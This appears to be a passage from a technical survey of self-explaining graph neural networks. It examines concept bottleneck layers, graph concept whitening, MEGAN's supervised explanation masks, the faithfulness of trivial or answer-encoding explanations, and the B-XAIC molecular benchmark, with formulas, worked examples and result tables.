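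The module was about as accurate as an ordinary GNN on seven datasets, five of them artificial graphs with planted motifs. It recovered the planted houses, grids and cycles, but the evidence is pictures of the extracted concepts beside the true motifs, without a score for how well they match. The *GCI* framework (2023) offers a quantitative way to interpret such concepts and includes a test on molecules.

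Averaging the node concepts also loses information about the whole graph. A graph of ten nodes with one five-node house can have the same average as a graph of twenty nodes with two such houses. *SHARCS* (2023) makes a similar criticism and sums the node concepts instead. *Subgraph Concept Networks* (Magister, Norcliffe and colleagues, 2026) divides each graph into subgraphs, computes a concept and an importance score for each subgraph, and predicts from the importance scores. On a dataset where the positive graphs contain a grid or a house but not both, the method raised accuracy from 80.4% to 89.5%.

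The new concepts explain less than the network's accuracy suggests. On a simpler dataset, where half the graphs contain a grid, the network was 99.4% accurate, but a decision tree given only the network's subgraph concepts was 61.6% accurate. Adding the importance scores raised the tree's accuracy to 97.6%. The decisive information therefore seems to be in the importance scores, which don't describe any structure.

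### Graph concept whitening

La Rosa starts from properties that chemists already use. Graph concept whitening adapts a technique that Chen, Bei and Rudin introduced for images in 2020. It replaces the normalisation layers of a trained GNN, which rescale the node vectors, with layers that also remove correlations between the entries (whitening) and then rotate the result. The rotation should make each chosen property correspond to one axis. Training looks for the rotation matrix $Q$, with columns $q_j$, that maximises

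$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{1}{n_j} \sum_{x \in X_j} q_j^\top g(x) \qquad \text{subject to } Q^\top Q = I$$

where $X_j$ is the set of $n_j$ training molecules with property $j$ and $g(x)$ is the whitened vector. Since a molecule has one vector per atom, La Rosa takes the largest value along the axis. Training alternates between two steps for up to 50 passes through the data. One adjusts the network to predict the task label with $Q$ fixed, and the other adjusts $Q$ with the network fixed.

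The condition on $Q$ keeps the axes at right angles, which is a problem for related properties. If the average vectors of two properties have the same length and are 30 degrees apart, each axis in the best perpendicular pair is 30 degrees away from its property's vector. The concepts for the blood-brain barrier task include two related counts, the number of nitrogen and oxygen atoms and the number of heteroatoms (atoms other than carbon and hydrogen), which include every nitrogen and oxygen atom. Whitening also separated the nitrogen and oxygen count from the polar surface area, which La Rosa considers a success. But chemists calculate that area mainly from nitrogen and oxygen atoms, so the separation may be a distortion.

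The new layers raised AUROC from 0.89 to 0.97 on the blood-brain barrier dataset, from 0.86 to 0.93 on BACE (inhibitors of an enzyme) and from 0.86 to 0.93 on ClinTox (toxicity in clinical trials). AUROC stayed at 0.80 on HIV (compounds tested against the virus). The choice of property seems to have mattered little, since La Rosa aligned one property at a time on ClinTox and all eight gave an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.95. There was no control with meaningless concepts, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the whitening or the additional training.

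The layer is also not a bottleneck, because only four to six of its 128 axes have a concept and the classifier can use all the others. A prediction may therefore depend mostly on axes without a name. *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds* (2025) applies the same technique to crystals, with physical quantities as concepts.

### The graph concept bottleneck layer

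*Revealing Combinatorial Reasoning of GNNs via Graph Concept Bottleneck Layer* (Niu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives every unit in the concept layer a target. Each concept is a subtree that records a node's label and its neighbours' labels, and at greater heights also the labels of the neighbours' neighbours. Ethanol without hydrogens has three subtrees of height 1: a carbon next to a carbon, a carbon between a carbon and an oxygen, and an oxygen next to a carbon. The similarly titled *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) links image concepts in a graph and isn't mainly about explaining graph inputs.

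The method counts every subtree in every graph and keeps the 64 at each height whose counts reveal most about the class. If $x$ is the vector of a graph's subtree counts at one height, the target for subtree $j$ is its cosine similarity to a vector with a 1 in position $j$ and 0 elsewhere, which simplifies to

$$c_j = \frac{x_j}{\|x\|}$$

In ethanol, each of the three subtrees occurs once, so each target is $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$. Propanol has one more carbon in the chain and four different subtrees, so each target is 0.5. The subtree for the carbon between a carbon and an oxygen occurs once in each molecule, but its target is lower in propanol, so the target measures a subtree's share of the molecule more than its presence.

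A GNN predicts the targets, and a sparse linear layer predicts the class from the GNN's concept scores. The loss is

$$\lambda_c\, \|\hat{c} - c\|^2 + \text{classification error} + \lambda_r \times \text{size of the linear layer's weights}$$

averaged over the training graphs. A second version replaces the counts with vectors from BERT, a language model that Niu and colleagues trained on lists of subtrees as if they were sentences. The target is then the similarity between the graph's vector and the subtree's vector. Related structures such as pyridine and pyrimidine rings can get similar targets this way.

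The table compares both versions with GIN, the same type of GNN without a concept layer. The last column shows the BERT version with randomly chosen subtrees. Like MUTAG, COX2 and DHFR contain molecules, while IMDB-M contains networks of actors.

| Dataset | GIN | Targets from counts | Targets from BERT | Random subtrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 89.4% | 93.5% | 93.6% | 92.5% |
| COX2 | 81.6% | 84.3% | 85.9% | 85.0% |
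| DHFR | 82.6% | 85.7% | 86.1% | 85.7% |
| IMDB-M | 50.9% | 52.5% | 53.1% | 53.0% |

Random concepts lower accuracy by at most 1.1 points, well within the variation between test sets, so accuracy hardly depends on which concepts the layer learns. Niu and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the last column that selecting good concepts matters. The result is less damning than Tapli and colleagues' result with random strings, because random subtrees are still real structures. A proof in *Concept Flow Models* (2026) may explain why random concepts do so well. It shows for image embeddings that a flat bottleneck of random concepts very probably keeps the classes separable once the number of concepts is proportional to the length of the embedding. In the graph layer the two numbers are equal, with 64 concepts per height and node vectors of length 64.

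Niu and colleagues tested the explanations on two datasets with annotated subgraphs, Solubility and Benzene. Atoms in the two most informative subtrees matched the annotations with an AUROC of 0.91 on Solubility and 0.84 on Benzene, compared with 0.56 and 0.66 for ProtGNN. However, the method ranks subtrees using their counts and the class labels, without the trained network, so the result shows that the chosen concepts suit the task but is not evidence of what the network uses.

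On DHFR, a dataset of molecules that may inhibit an enzyme, two of the most heavily weighted concepts correspond to purine and pteridine rings, which biochemists know are important for such inhibitors. But a subtree can't always identify a ring, because a carbon in a ring of five carbons has the same subtree as one in a ring of six or in the middle of a long chain. The researchers named these concepts by tracing the subtrees back to the molecules that contain them, so the names may not fit other molecules.

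Editing the concept scores of misclassified DHFR molecules fixed only 12 errors and raised accuracy from 85.7% to 87.3%, which implies that about eight in nine errors remained. In the BERT version, Niu and colleagues changed the linear layer's weights instead of the scores. Changing the purine concept's weights fixed 11 errors and caused 6, changing the pteridine concept's weights fixed 8 and caused 5, and changing both fixed 15 and caused 8. The joint change therefore fixed fewer errors than the two separate changes combined (15 against 19) and had a smaller net gain (7 against 8), although Niu and colleagues describe it as more than their sum.

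### Concepts about relations

Some explanations need a concept that describes two things at once. In *Relational Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), Barbiero, Giannini and colleagues predict such concepts and combine them into a label. For example, a model might have to decide whether Ann is Cara's grandmother, using the concept "is a parent of" for pairs of people. It considers everyone who could link the two and keeps the strongest case:

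$$\text{grandparent}(\text{Ann}, \text{Cara}) = \max_y\, f\big(\text{parent}(\text{Ann}, y),\ \text{parent}(y, \text{Cara})\big)$$

Suppose $f$ multiplies the two scores. If the invented scores are 0.9 and 0.8 through Bob, and 0.2 and 0.9 through Dan, the results are 0.72 and 0.18. The model answers yes because Bob is probably Ann's child and Cara's parent. A bottleneck with separate concepts for Ann and Cara couldn't express this reason. If a user knows that Bob isn't Cara's parent and sets that score to 0, the highest result falls to 0.18. Barbiero and colleagues report that their models match the accuracy of relational networks without concepts and respond well to corrections.

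### What the targets are worth

A concept label from a program looks objective, but the program may be counting atoms or estimating something that only a laboratory can measure.

| Target | Where it comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Many nitrogen and oxygen atoms | An exact count | The threshold is the dataset's average, so it changes with the dataset |
| High logP (preference for fat over water) | A formula that estimates a measurable quantity | The estimate can differ from the measurement |
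| High drug-likeness (QED) | A formula fitted to existing oral drugs | It reflects a judgement and overlaps with other properties |
| Subtree, from counts | An exact count, rescaled | It depends on the rest of the graph |
| Subtree, from BERT | A score from another model | It can be high when the subtree is absent |
| Expert's label | A person who examines the input | Experts make mistakes, and their time is expensive |

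Neither La Rosa nor Niu and colleagues checked the targets against measurements or an expert's labels. La Rosa shows three molecules that strongly activate the heteroatom axis, with the highest importance on their nitrogen and oxygen atoms. This is some evidence that the axis is aligned, but it comes from only three examples. Neither work reports how accurately the network predicts the concepts, so users can't tell how far to trust a concept score. *GlassMol* (2026) also applies concept bottleneck models to molecular properties.

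Neither work tests for leakage, but one of Niu and colleagues' baselines provides some evidence of it. An older method that classifies graphs from exact subtree counts reached 87.4% on MUTAG and 82.4% on DHFR, several points below the concept layer trained on counts. The layer's scores may contain information beyond the counts, although the layer could also have done better because it used fewer subtrees or a different classifier.

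Leakage should be easier to test on molecules than on photographs, because a program can calculate the true value of most of these concepts for any molecule. The leakage scores that Skirzyński and colleagues used require only true concept values, predicted ones and task labels. Researchers could also alter a molecule by one atom, recalculate its properties and check whether the right concept scores change. If the concepts were labelled by experts instead, an expert would have to label every altered molecule again.

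## MEGAN: training a graph network's explanations to match known motifs

MEGAN is a self-explaining graph network without prototypes or concepts. It outputs importance masks over atoms and bonds, and its developers trained it to match these masks to known motifs. If someone knows which atoms and bonds make up the motif in each training molecule, the target is 1 for those and 0 for the rest. This requires no rule for pairing prototypes with motifs and no target score for every property, so MEGAN shows how well explanation supervision works on graphs when the target is easy to define.

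### GNES: training a mask computed from gradients

Gao, Sun and colleagues had already trained graph masks on annotations in 2021, with a method for ordinary GNNs called GNES. Its masks come from gradients, much like the explanations that Ross and colleagues constrained. Teufel, Torresi and colleagues (2022), in *MEGAN*, give the importance of node $n$ at layer $l$ as

$$M_n^{(l)} = \Big\| \operatorname{ReLU}\Big( g\Big(\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial F_n^{(l)}}\Big) \cdot h\big(F_n^{(l)}\big) \Big) \Big\|$$

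where $F_n^{(l)}$ is the node's vector and the derivative is the gradient of the score for class $c$ with respect to that vector. ReLU replaces negative values with 0. The functions $g$ and $h$ are placeholders, and different choices give different existing heat-map methods. A similar formula covers the edges.

GNES uses the usual loss for explanation supervision, with one error term for the node mask and another for the edge mask. It also penalizes the two masks for being large or disagreeing with each other.

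*Global explanation supervision for Graph Neural Networks* (2024), a follow-up by the GNES team, notes that explanation supervision can't use post-hoc methods such as GNNExplainer, because they find each graph's mask through a separate search that isn't differentiable with respect to the network's weights.

The follow-up uses one annotated mask per class instead of one per graph, which saves a lot of annotation. It reports better predictions and explanations on three real datasets. But a single mask fits every graph in a class only if the nodes correspond across graphs. They do in brain networks, where each node is a brain region, but not in molecules, where atom 5 in one molecule doesn't correspond to atom 5 in another.

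### How MEGAN uses its masks

When the label is a number, a single mask can't show whether a part of the input raises or lowers it. For example, long carbon chains make a molecule less soluble in water, while many groups with oxygen or nitrogen make it more soluble. A single mask can only mark both as important. MEGAN therefore produces several masks, called channels, and the user chooses how many.

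Each layer has one attention head per channel. A head computes a number for every edge, and a softmax over the edges arriving at a node turns these numbers into weights for averaging the neighbours' vectors. The layer's output is the average of all heads' results. To get the importance of an edge in channel $k$, MEGAN adds up the numbers that the channel's heads computed for it in all layers and scales the sum to between 0 and 1. A node's importance $V_{i,k}$ is the pooled importance of its edges multiplied by a score computed from its final vector $H_i$.

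The node masks then weight the last sum before the prediction:

$$h^{(k)} = \sum_i V_{i,k}\, H_i$$

A small network predicts the label from the vectors $h^{(k)}$ of all channels. Take ethanol again, with invented values and final vectors that consist of a single number:

| Atom | Final vector | Importance, negative channel | Importance, positive channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| End carbon | 2 | 0.8 | 0 |
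| Middle carbon | 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Oxygen | 4 | 0 | 0.9 |

The negative channel passes on $1.6 + 0.7 = 2.3$ and the positive channel $0.1 + 3.6 = 3.7$. An atom with no importance in either channel would add nothing to these sums, so the prediction passes through the node masks. But as in the earlier ethanol example, that atom's information can still reach the prediction through its neighbours' vectors.

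The edge masks are less closely connected to the prediction. Adding 5 to the numbers of all edges that arrive at one node leaves their softmax weights unchanged but moves their importance towards 1. The prediction then changes only through changes in the node masks.

Nothing so far makes one channel negative and the other positive. Without annotations, MEGAN uses what Teufel and colleagues call explanation co-training. The importance scores of all nodes in the negative channel have to add up to an estimate of how far the target lies below a reference value, usually the training average, and the positive channel does the same for targets above it. The full loss is

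$$L_{\text{pred}} + \gamma\, L_{\text{exp}} + \beta\, L_{\text{sparsity}}$$

where $L_{\text{exp}}$ is the error of these estimates and $L_{\text{sparsity}}$ penalises large masks. In the supervised version, Teufel and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0 and train the node and edge masks on annotated masks instead. They write that MEGAN and GNES were, to their knowledge, "the only methods capable of explanation supervision for node and edge attributional explanations". That was a statement about the field a few years ago, and researchers have since trained the masks of other graph networks on chosen targets.

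### The RbMotifs experiment

Teufel and colleagues tested supervision on RbMotifs, a set of 5,000 random graphs with coloured nodes. Some graphs contain small motifs. Each motif made mostly of red nodes adds a fixed amount to the graph's target value, and each one made mostly of blue nodes subtracts a fixed amount. The target is the sum of these contributions plus a little noise, so the motifs are the correct explanation by construction.

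The researchers trained each model 25 times. In the first experiment, a single mask had to cover all the red and blue motifs. The measure $r^2$ is the share of the variation in the target that the model predicts. AUROC here measures how reliably motif nodes and edges get higher importance than other nodes and edges, respectively. Relative fidelity is the change in the prediction after removing the highlighted part, minus the change after removing a random part of the same size.

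| Method | $r^2$ | Nodes (AUROC) | Edges (AUROC) | Relative fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients, post hoc | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.57 ± 0.14 |
| GNNExplainer, post hoc | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.78 ± 0.20 |
| GNES, supervised | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.50 ± 0.22 |
| GNES, modified and supervised | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.74 ± 0.13 |
| MEGAN, unsupervised | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 1.10 ± 3.03 |
| MEGAN, supervised | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.53 ± 0.17 |

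With supervision, MEGAN's masks matched the motifs almost perfectly. GNES did much worse, but it wasn't designed for this task. It multiplies each node's activation by its gradient and applies ReLU, which sets negative products to 0 and so discards the nodes that lower the target. For example, a blue node with an activation of 2 and a gradient of −3 has a product of −6, which becomes 0. Teufel and colleagues improved the results by replacing ReLU with the absolute value. They reimplemented GNES for both the original and modified versions because the original code handled only binary classification, one graph at a time.

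MEGAN's average fidelity fell from 1.10 to 0.53 with supervision, but the drop could easily be chance, because an average over 25 runs with a spread of 3.03 is uncertain by about 0.6. The supervised network also scored below GNNExplainer. The spreads in that comparison are small enough for the difference to be real, although the two methods explain different networks.

Part of the reason may be that this measure can give a correct mask a low score. Suppose a graph has a red motif that adds 1 to the target and a blue motif that subtracts 1. A perfect mask covers both, and removing both leaves the target at 0, so the fidelity is about 0. A mask that misses the blue motif scores about 1. In the example Teufel and colleagues show, GNNExplainer highlights only the positive motif.

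In the second experiment, MEGAN had two channels, one for each colour. The fidelity score came from switching off one channel at a time at the final sum and checking whether the prediction moved in the right direction, which avoids the cancellation. If a prediction of 1.0 rises to 2.5 without the negative channel and falls to −0.5 without the positive one, the score is 1.5. A change in the wrong direction counts as negative.

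| MEGAN with two channels | $r^2$ | Nodes (AUROC) | Edges (AUROC) | Fidelity by channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-training, no annotations | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 2.06 ± 0.85 |
| Supervised | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.11 ± 0.36 |

Annotations helped less here, mostly with the edges, and didn't improve $r^2$. Teufel and colleagues take the single-channel gain from 0.92 to 0.95 as a sign that explanations give the network extra information about the task. That seems fair, but a network with a second channel and co-training also reached 0.95 without annotations.

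Teufel and colleagues wrote the rule themselves, so a mismatch can't be due to an annotator's judgement, and a near-perfect match shows that MEGAN's masks can be trained to match a target of this kind. The experiment is weaker evidence about what the network relies on, because the motifs consist mostly of red or blue nodes, and a network might predict part of the target from the amount of red and blue without recognising any shape. Unlike Bontempelli and colleagues' experiment with coloured squares, it also had no confound for the network to unlearn.

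On real data, Teufel and colleagues used only co-training, so they did not test whether supervision helps on molecules. For about 10,000 molecules with measured solubility, MEGAN predicted as well as an ordinary attention network ($R^2$ of 0.93 for both). Its negative channel consistently highlighted large carbon structures, and its positive channel mostly highlighted groups with nitrogen or oxygen, as a chemist would expect. On film reviews converted to graphs, it marked "breathtaking" as positive and "bad" as negative, but also "director" as positive and "criminal" as negative. In rare training runs the two channels swapped meanings, so users have to check what each channel represents after training.

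### Explanations that fit more than one rule

MEGAN's loss penalises large masks, as do the losses of many self-explaining graph networks. In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of penalty in networks where one part selects a subgraph and a second part classifies it. They proved that if such a network is always right and its mask contains only 0s and 1s, the loss is lowest exactly when every explanation is a smallest subgraph that still gets the same label as the whole graph. They call such explanations trivial. Their proof doesn't cover MEGAN, but MEGAN's loss similarly favours small masks.

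A trivial explanation may reveal very little about the rule behind the label. Suppose one classifier outputs yes if a graph has at least one edge, and another outputs yes if no node is isolated. Both output yes for a single edge with its two end nodes, and for nothing smaller. Any one edge is therefore a trivial explanation for either classifier on every graph where both output yes, such as a triangle. When both output no, the trivial explanation is any single node. A user couldn't tell from these explanations which of the two rules the network follows.

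Trivial explanations can also identify the wrong part of the graph. Suppose a graph has three nodes, and an edge connects only the first two. The second classifier answers no because the third node is isolated. But any node is isolated once it is cut out of the graph, so the first node is just as good a trivial explanation as the third.

By a common definition, an explanation is faithful if it is sufficient (changing the rest of the graph doesn't change the prediction) and necessary (changing the explanation does). One edge of the triangle is sufficient for "has an edge" but not at all necessary, because two edges remain after its removal. Azzolin and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the sufficiency and necessity scores, so the faithfulness of this explanation is 0.

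If the label depends only on whether a motif is present, a trivial explanation of a positive graph provably guarantees the prediction, whatever else from the graph surrounds it. This helps in chemistry, where many rules have that form. But if a molecule has two nitro groups and either would be enough for the label, a trivial explanation contains only one of them, while a chemist would mark both. Supervision would then push the mask to cover both groups, while the size penalty would push it to cover only one. The proof also doesn't extend to RbMotifs, where the target is a sum to which every motif contributes.

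### Masks that only encode the answer

The analysis of trivial explanations assumes that the second part of the network labels subgraphs by the true rule. In practice the two parts are trained together, so the first can learn to encode the label in its choice of subgraph, and the second can learn to decode it. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with graphs of red and blue nodes, labelled positive if blue nodes outnumber red ones. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, which do not affect the label.

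The first part of the network can count the colours, then select the violet node if there are more blue nodes than red and the green node otherwise. The second part outputs "positive" for the violet node and "negative" for the green one. Every prediction is correct, but every explanation consists of a node that is irrelevant to the task and omits the red and blue nodes that determine the correct answer. Azzolin and colleagues prove that for five published designs such a solution can reach the lowest possible loss, so more training data wouldn't rule it out. They also found that ordinary training can produce such explanations.

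Standard faithfulness tests can miss these unfaithful explanations. One test deletes the explanation and checks whether the prediction changes. Deleting the green node from a negative graph leaves the second part of the network without a signal it can use, so the prediction changes and the green node looks necessary. Another test deletes everything except the explanation. With no red or blue nodes left, the count is a tie, so the network selects the green node again and still predicts "negative", which makes the green node look sufficient too. This second test does detect the problem on a positive graph, because the tie makes the network try to select the green node when only the violet one is left. Azzolin and colleagues propose a new measure, EST, which tries many kinds of change to the rest of the graph, and report that it reliably marks such explanations as unfaithful.

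They also show that a loss that trains masks towards chosen targets can produce masks close to human ground truth in networks that still rely on features outside those masks. Supervised MEGAN's AUROC of 0.98 therefore doesn't show that its predictions depend on the motifs alone. We can't determine this from its per-channel fidelity score either, because that score is computed by removing only what the mask highlights and leaving the rest of the graph unchanged.

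### Masks that change on a second look

If a mask contains the evidence for a prediction, the network should produce about the same mask when it receives only the masked graph, but often it doesn't. In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to message passing. Masking a graph changes the messages that nodes receive. This changes the nodes' vectors, which the network uses to compute its edge scores.

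On BA-2Motifs, an artificial dataset with planted motifs, the edges whose scores changed were mostly outside the motif, and the scores of motif edges changed little. Tai and colleagues suggest that the network learns a stable signal for some edges, while the scores of others depend on their surroundings. With the strongest penalty on mask size, accuracy fell from at least 95% to about 81%, and the scores of motif edges also came to depend on their surroundings.

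They use the instability to correct the mask. If an edge scores $m^{(1)}$ at first and $m^{(2)}$ on the second pass, its new score is

$$\tilde{m} = \max\big(0,\ (1 - \eta\,|m^{(1)} - m^{(2)}|)\, m^{(1)}\big)$$

Suppose a motif edge scores 0.7 both times, while another edge scores 0.8 and then 0.3. With $\eta = 1$, the motif edge keeps its 0.7 and the other drops to 0.4, so the motif edge correctly ranks higher. The correction needs no training and adds 4–6% to the computing time. Tai and colleagues report that it improves explanations for several networks and datasets.

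However, the network made its original prediction with the original mask. If the 0.8 edge influenced that prediction, the corrected mask understates the edge's role, even though it matches the annotation better. A stable mask also isn't necessarily meaningful, since the network that signals "negative" with a green node would select the same node again on the second pass.

### When the ground truth isn't the network's reason

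All comparisons with known motifs assume that a network that predicts well must use the motif. Faber and colleagues questioned this in 2021. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises several of their objections, which concern post-hoc explanations. Suppose graphs of class A contain one motif and graphs of class B another. A network can learn to detect only motif B and predict A by default, using its constant (bias) terms. An explanation method that doesn't find motif A then describes the network correctly but gets a low score.

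A method can also score well without looking at the network. If the motif always surrounds the node being explained, highlighting the nearest neighbours matches the ground truth. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* adds that on some existing datasets even a random node or edge does well, and its generator of artificial graphs is meant to avoid these problems.

The annotation may also contain more than the network needs. The house motif, a square with a triangle on top, is the standard target in artificial datasets. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that for several types of node, the square or the triangle alone led to the correct prediction about as reliably as the whole house. It recommends searching for the smallest motif that works for the particular network and using that as the ground truth.

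Training on annotations would put the mask on motif A in every graph of class A, but the network could still predict the label from the absence of motif B alone. Users would then no longer see the low score that might have alerted them to this.

### B-XAIC: molecules with known rules

One way to address Faber and colleagues' objection is to check separately whether the network uses the annotated part. Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025), in *B-XAIC Dataset*, do this for real molecules. They took 50,000 molecules from ChEMBL, a public database of drug-like compounds, and defined seven yes-or-no tasks by explicit rules. Three tasks are to detect boron, phosphorus and halogens such as chlorine, respectively. Two are to detect larger patterns: indole (two fused rings) and PAINS, a published list of 480 structures that tend to cause false alarms in drug screening. The last two are to detect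 whether a molecule has more than four rings and whether it has a ring of more than six atoms. A program can mark the atoms and bonds responsible for each positive label.

This is more reliable ground truth than MUTAG offers, because MUTAG's labels come from laboratory experiments and may depend on more than the known motifs. B-XAIC also specifies that no atom should stand out in a molecule without the pattern. In the boron task, 98% of the molecules contain no boron. MEGAN could meet the requirement by giving every atom in these molecules an importance of 0. Its final sum would then be 0 for all of them, and it could learn to answer "no boron" in that case.

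Proszewska and colleagues tested what an ordinary GIN, trained without explanation supervision, used to make its predictions. They replaced the annotated atoms with carbon and measured how well the predictions still agreed with the original labels.

| Task | F1, original molecules | F1, annotated atoms replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Boron | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| Phosphorus | 99.9% | 0.9% |
| Halogens | 100.0% | 0.2% |
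| Indole | 99.3% | 8.6% |
| PAINS | 94.0% | 39.6% |

The network evidently needs the annotated atoms in the first four tasks. For PAINS it still gave many of the original answers, so it may partly rely on other atoms, or on the shape of the pattern, which survives the replacement. In the first four tasks, the network was also right on 98% to 100% of artificial molecules built from random atoms, half of which contained the pattern, so it doesn't seem to depend much on what normally surrounds a pattern.

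Even for such a network, post-hoc explanations were often poor. Saliency, the plain gradient method, ranked the relevant atoms well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. But in molecules without the pattern, it still singled out some atoms about half the time. The results also cast some doubt on ProtGNN, which had seemed to lose little accuracy on older datasets. With GIN as its encoder, it was much worse than plain GIN at counting rings (a macro-averaged F1 of 78.7% against 99.5%). Proszewska and colleagues also point out that ProtGNN can't highlight separate fragments of a molecule.

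In *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, Proszewska and Siddharth (2026) no longer treat agreement with ground truth as enough. Two of their ten measures for self-explaining graph networks assess this agreement, and the others include sufficiency, necessity and stability under small changes to the graph. Proszewska and colleagues used B-XAIC's atom and bond masks only for evaluation, but the masks could also serve as training targets for a network like MEGAN, which could then go through the same tests with replaced and random atoms.
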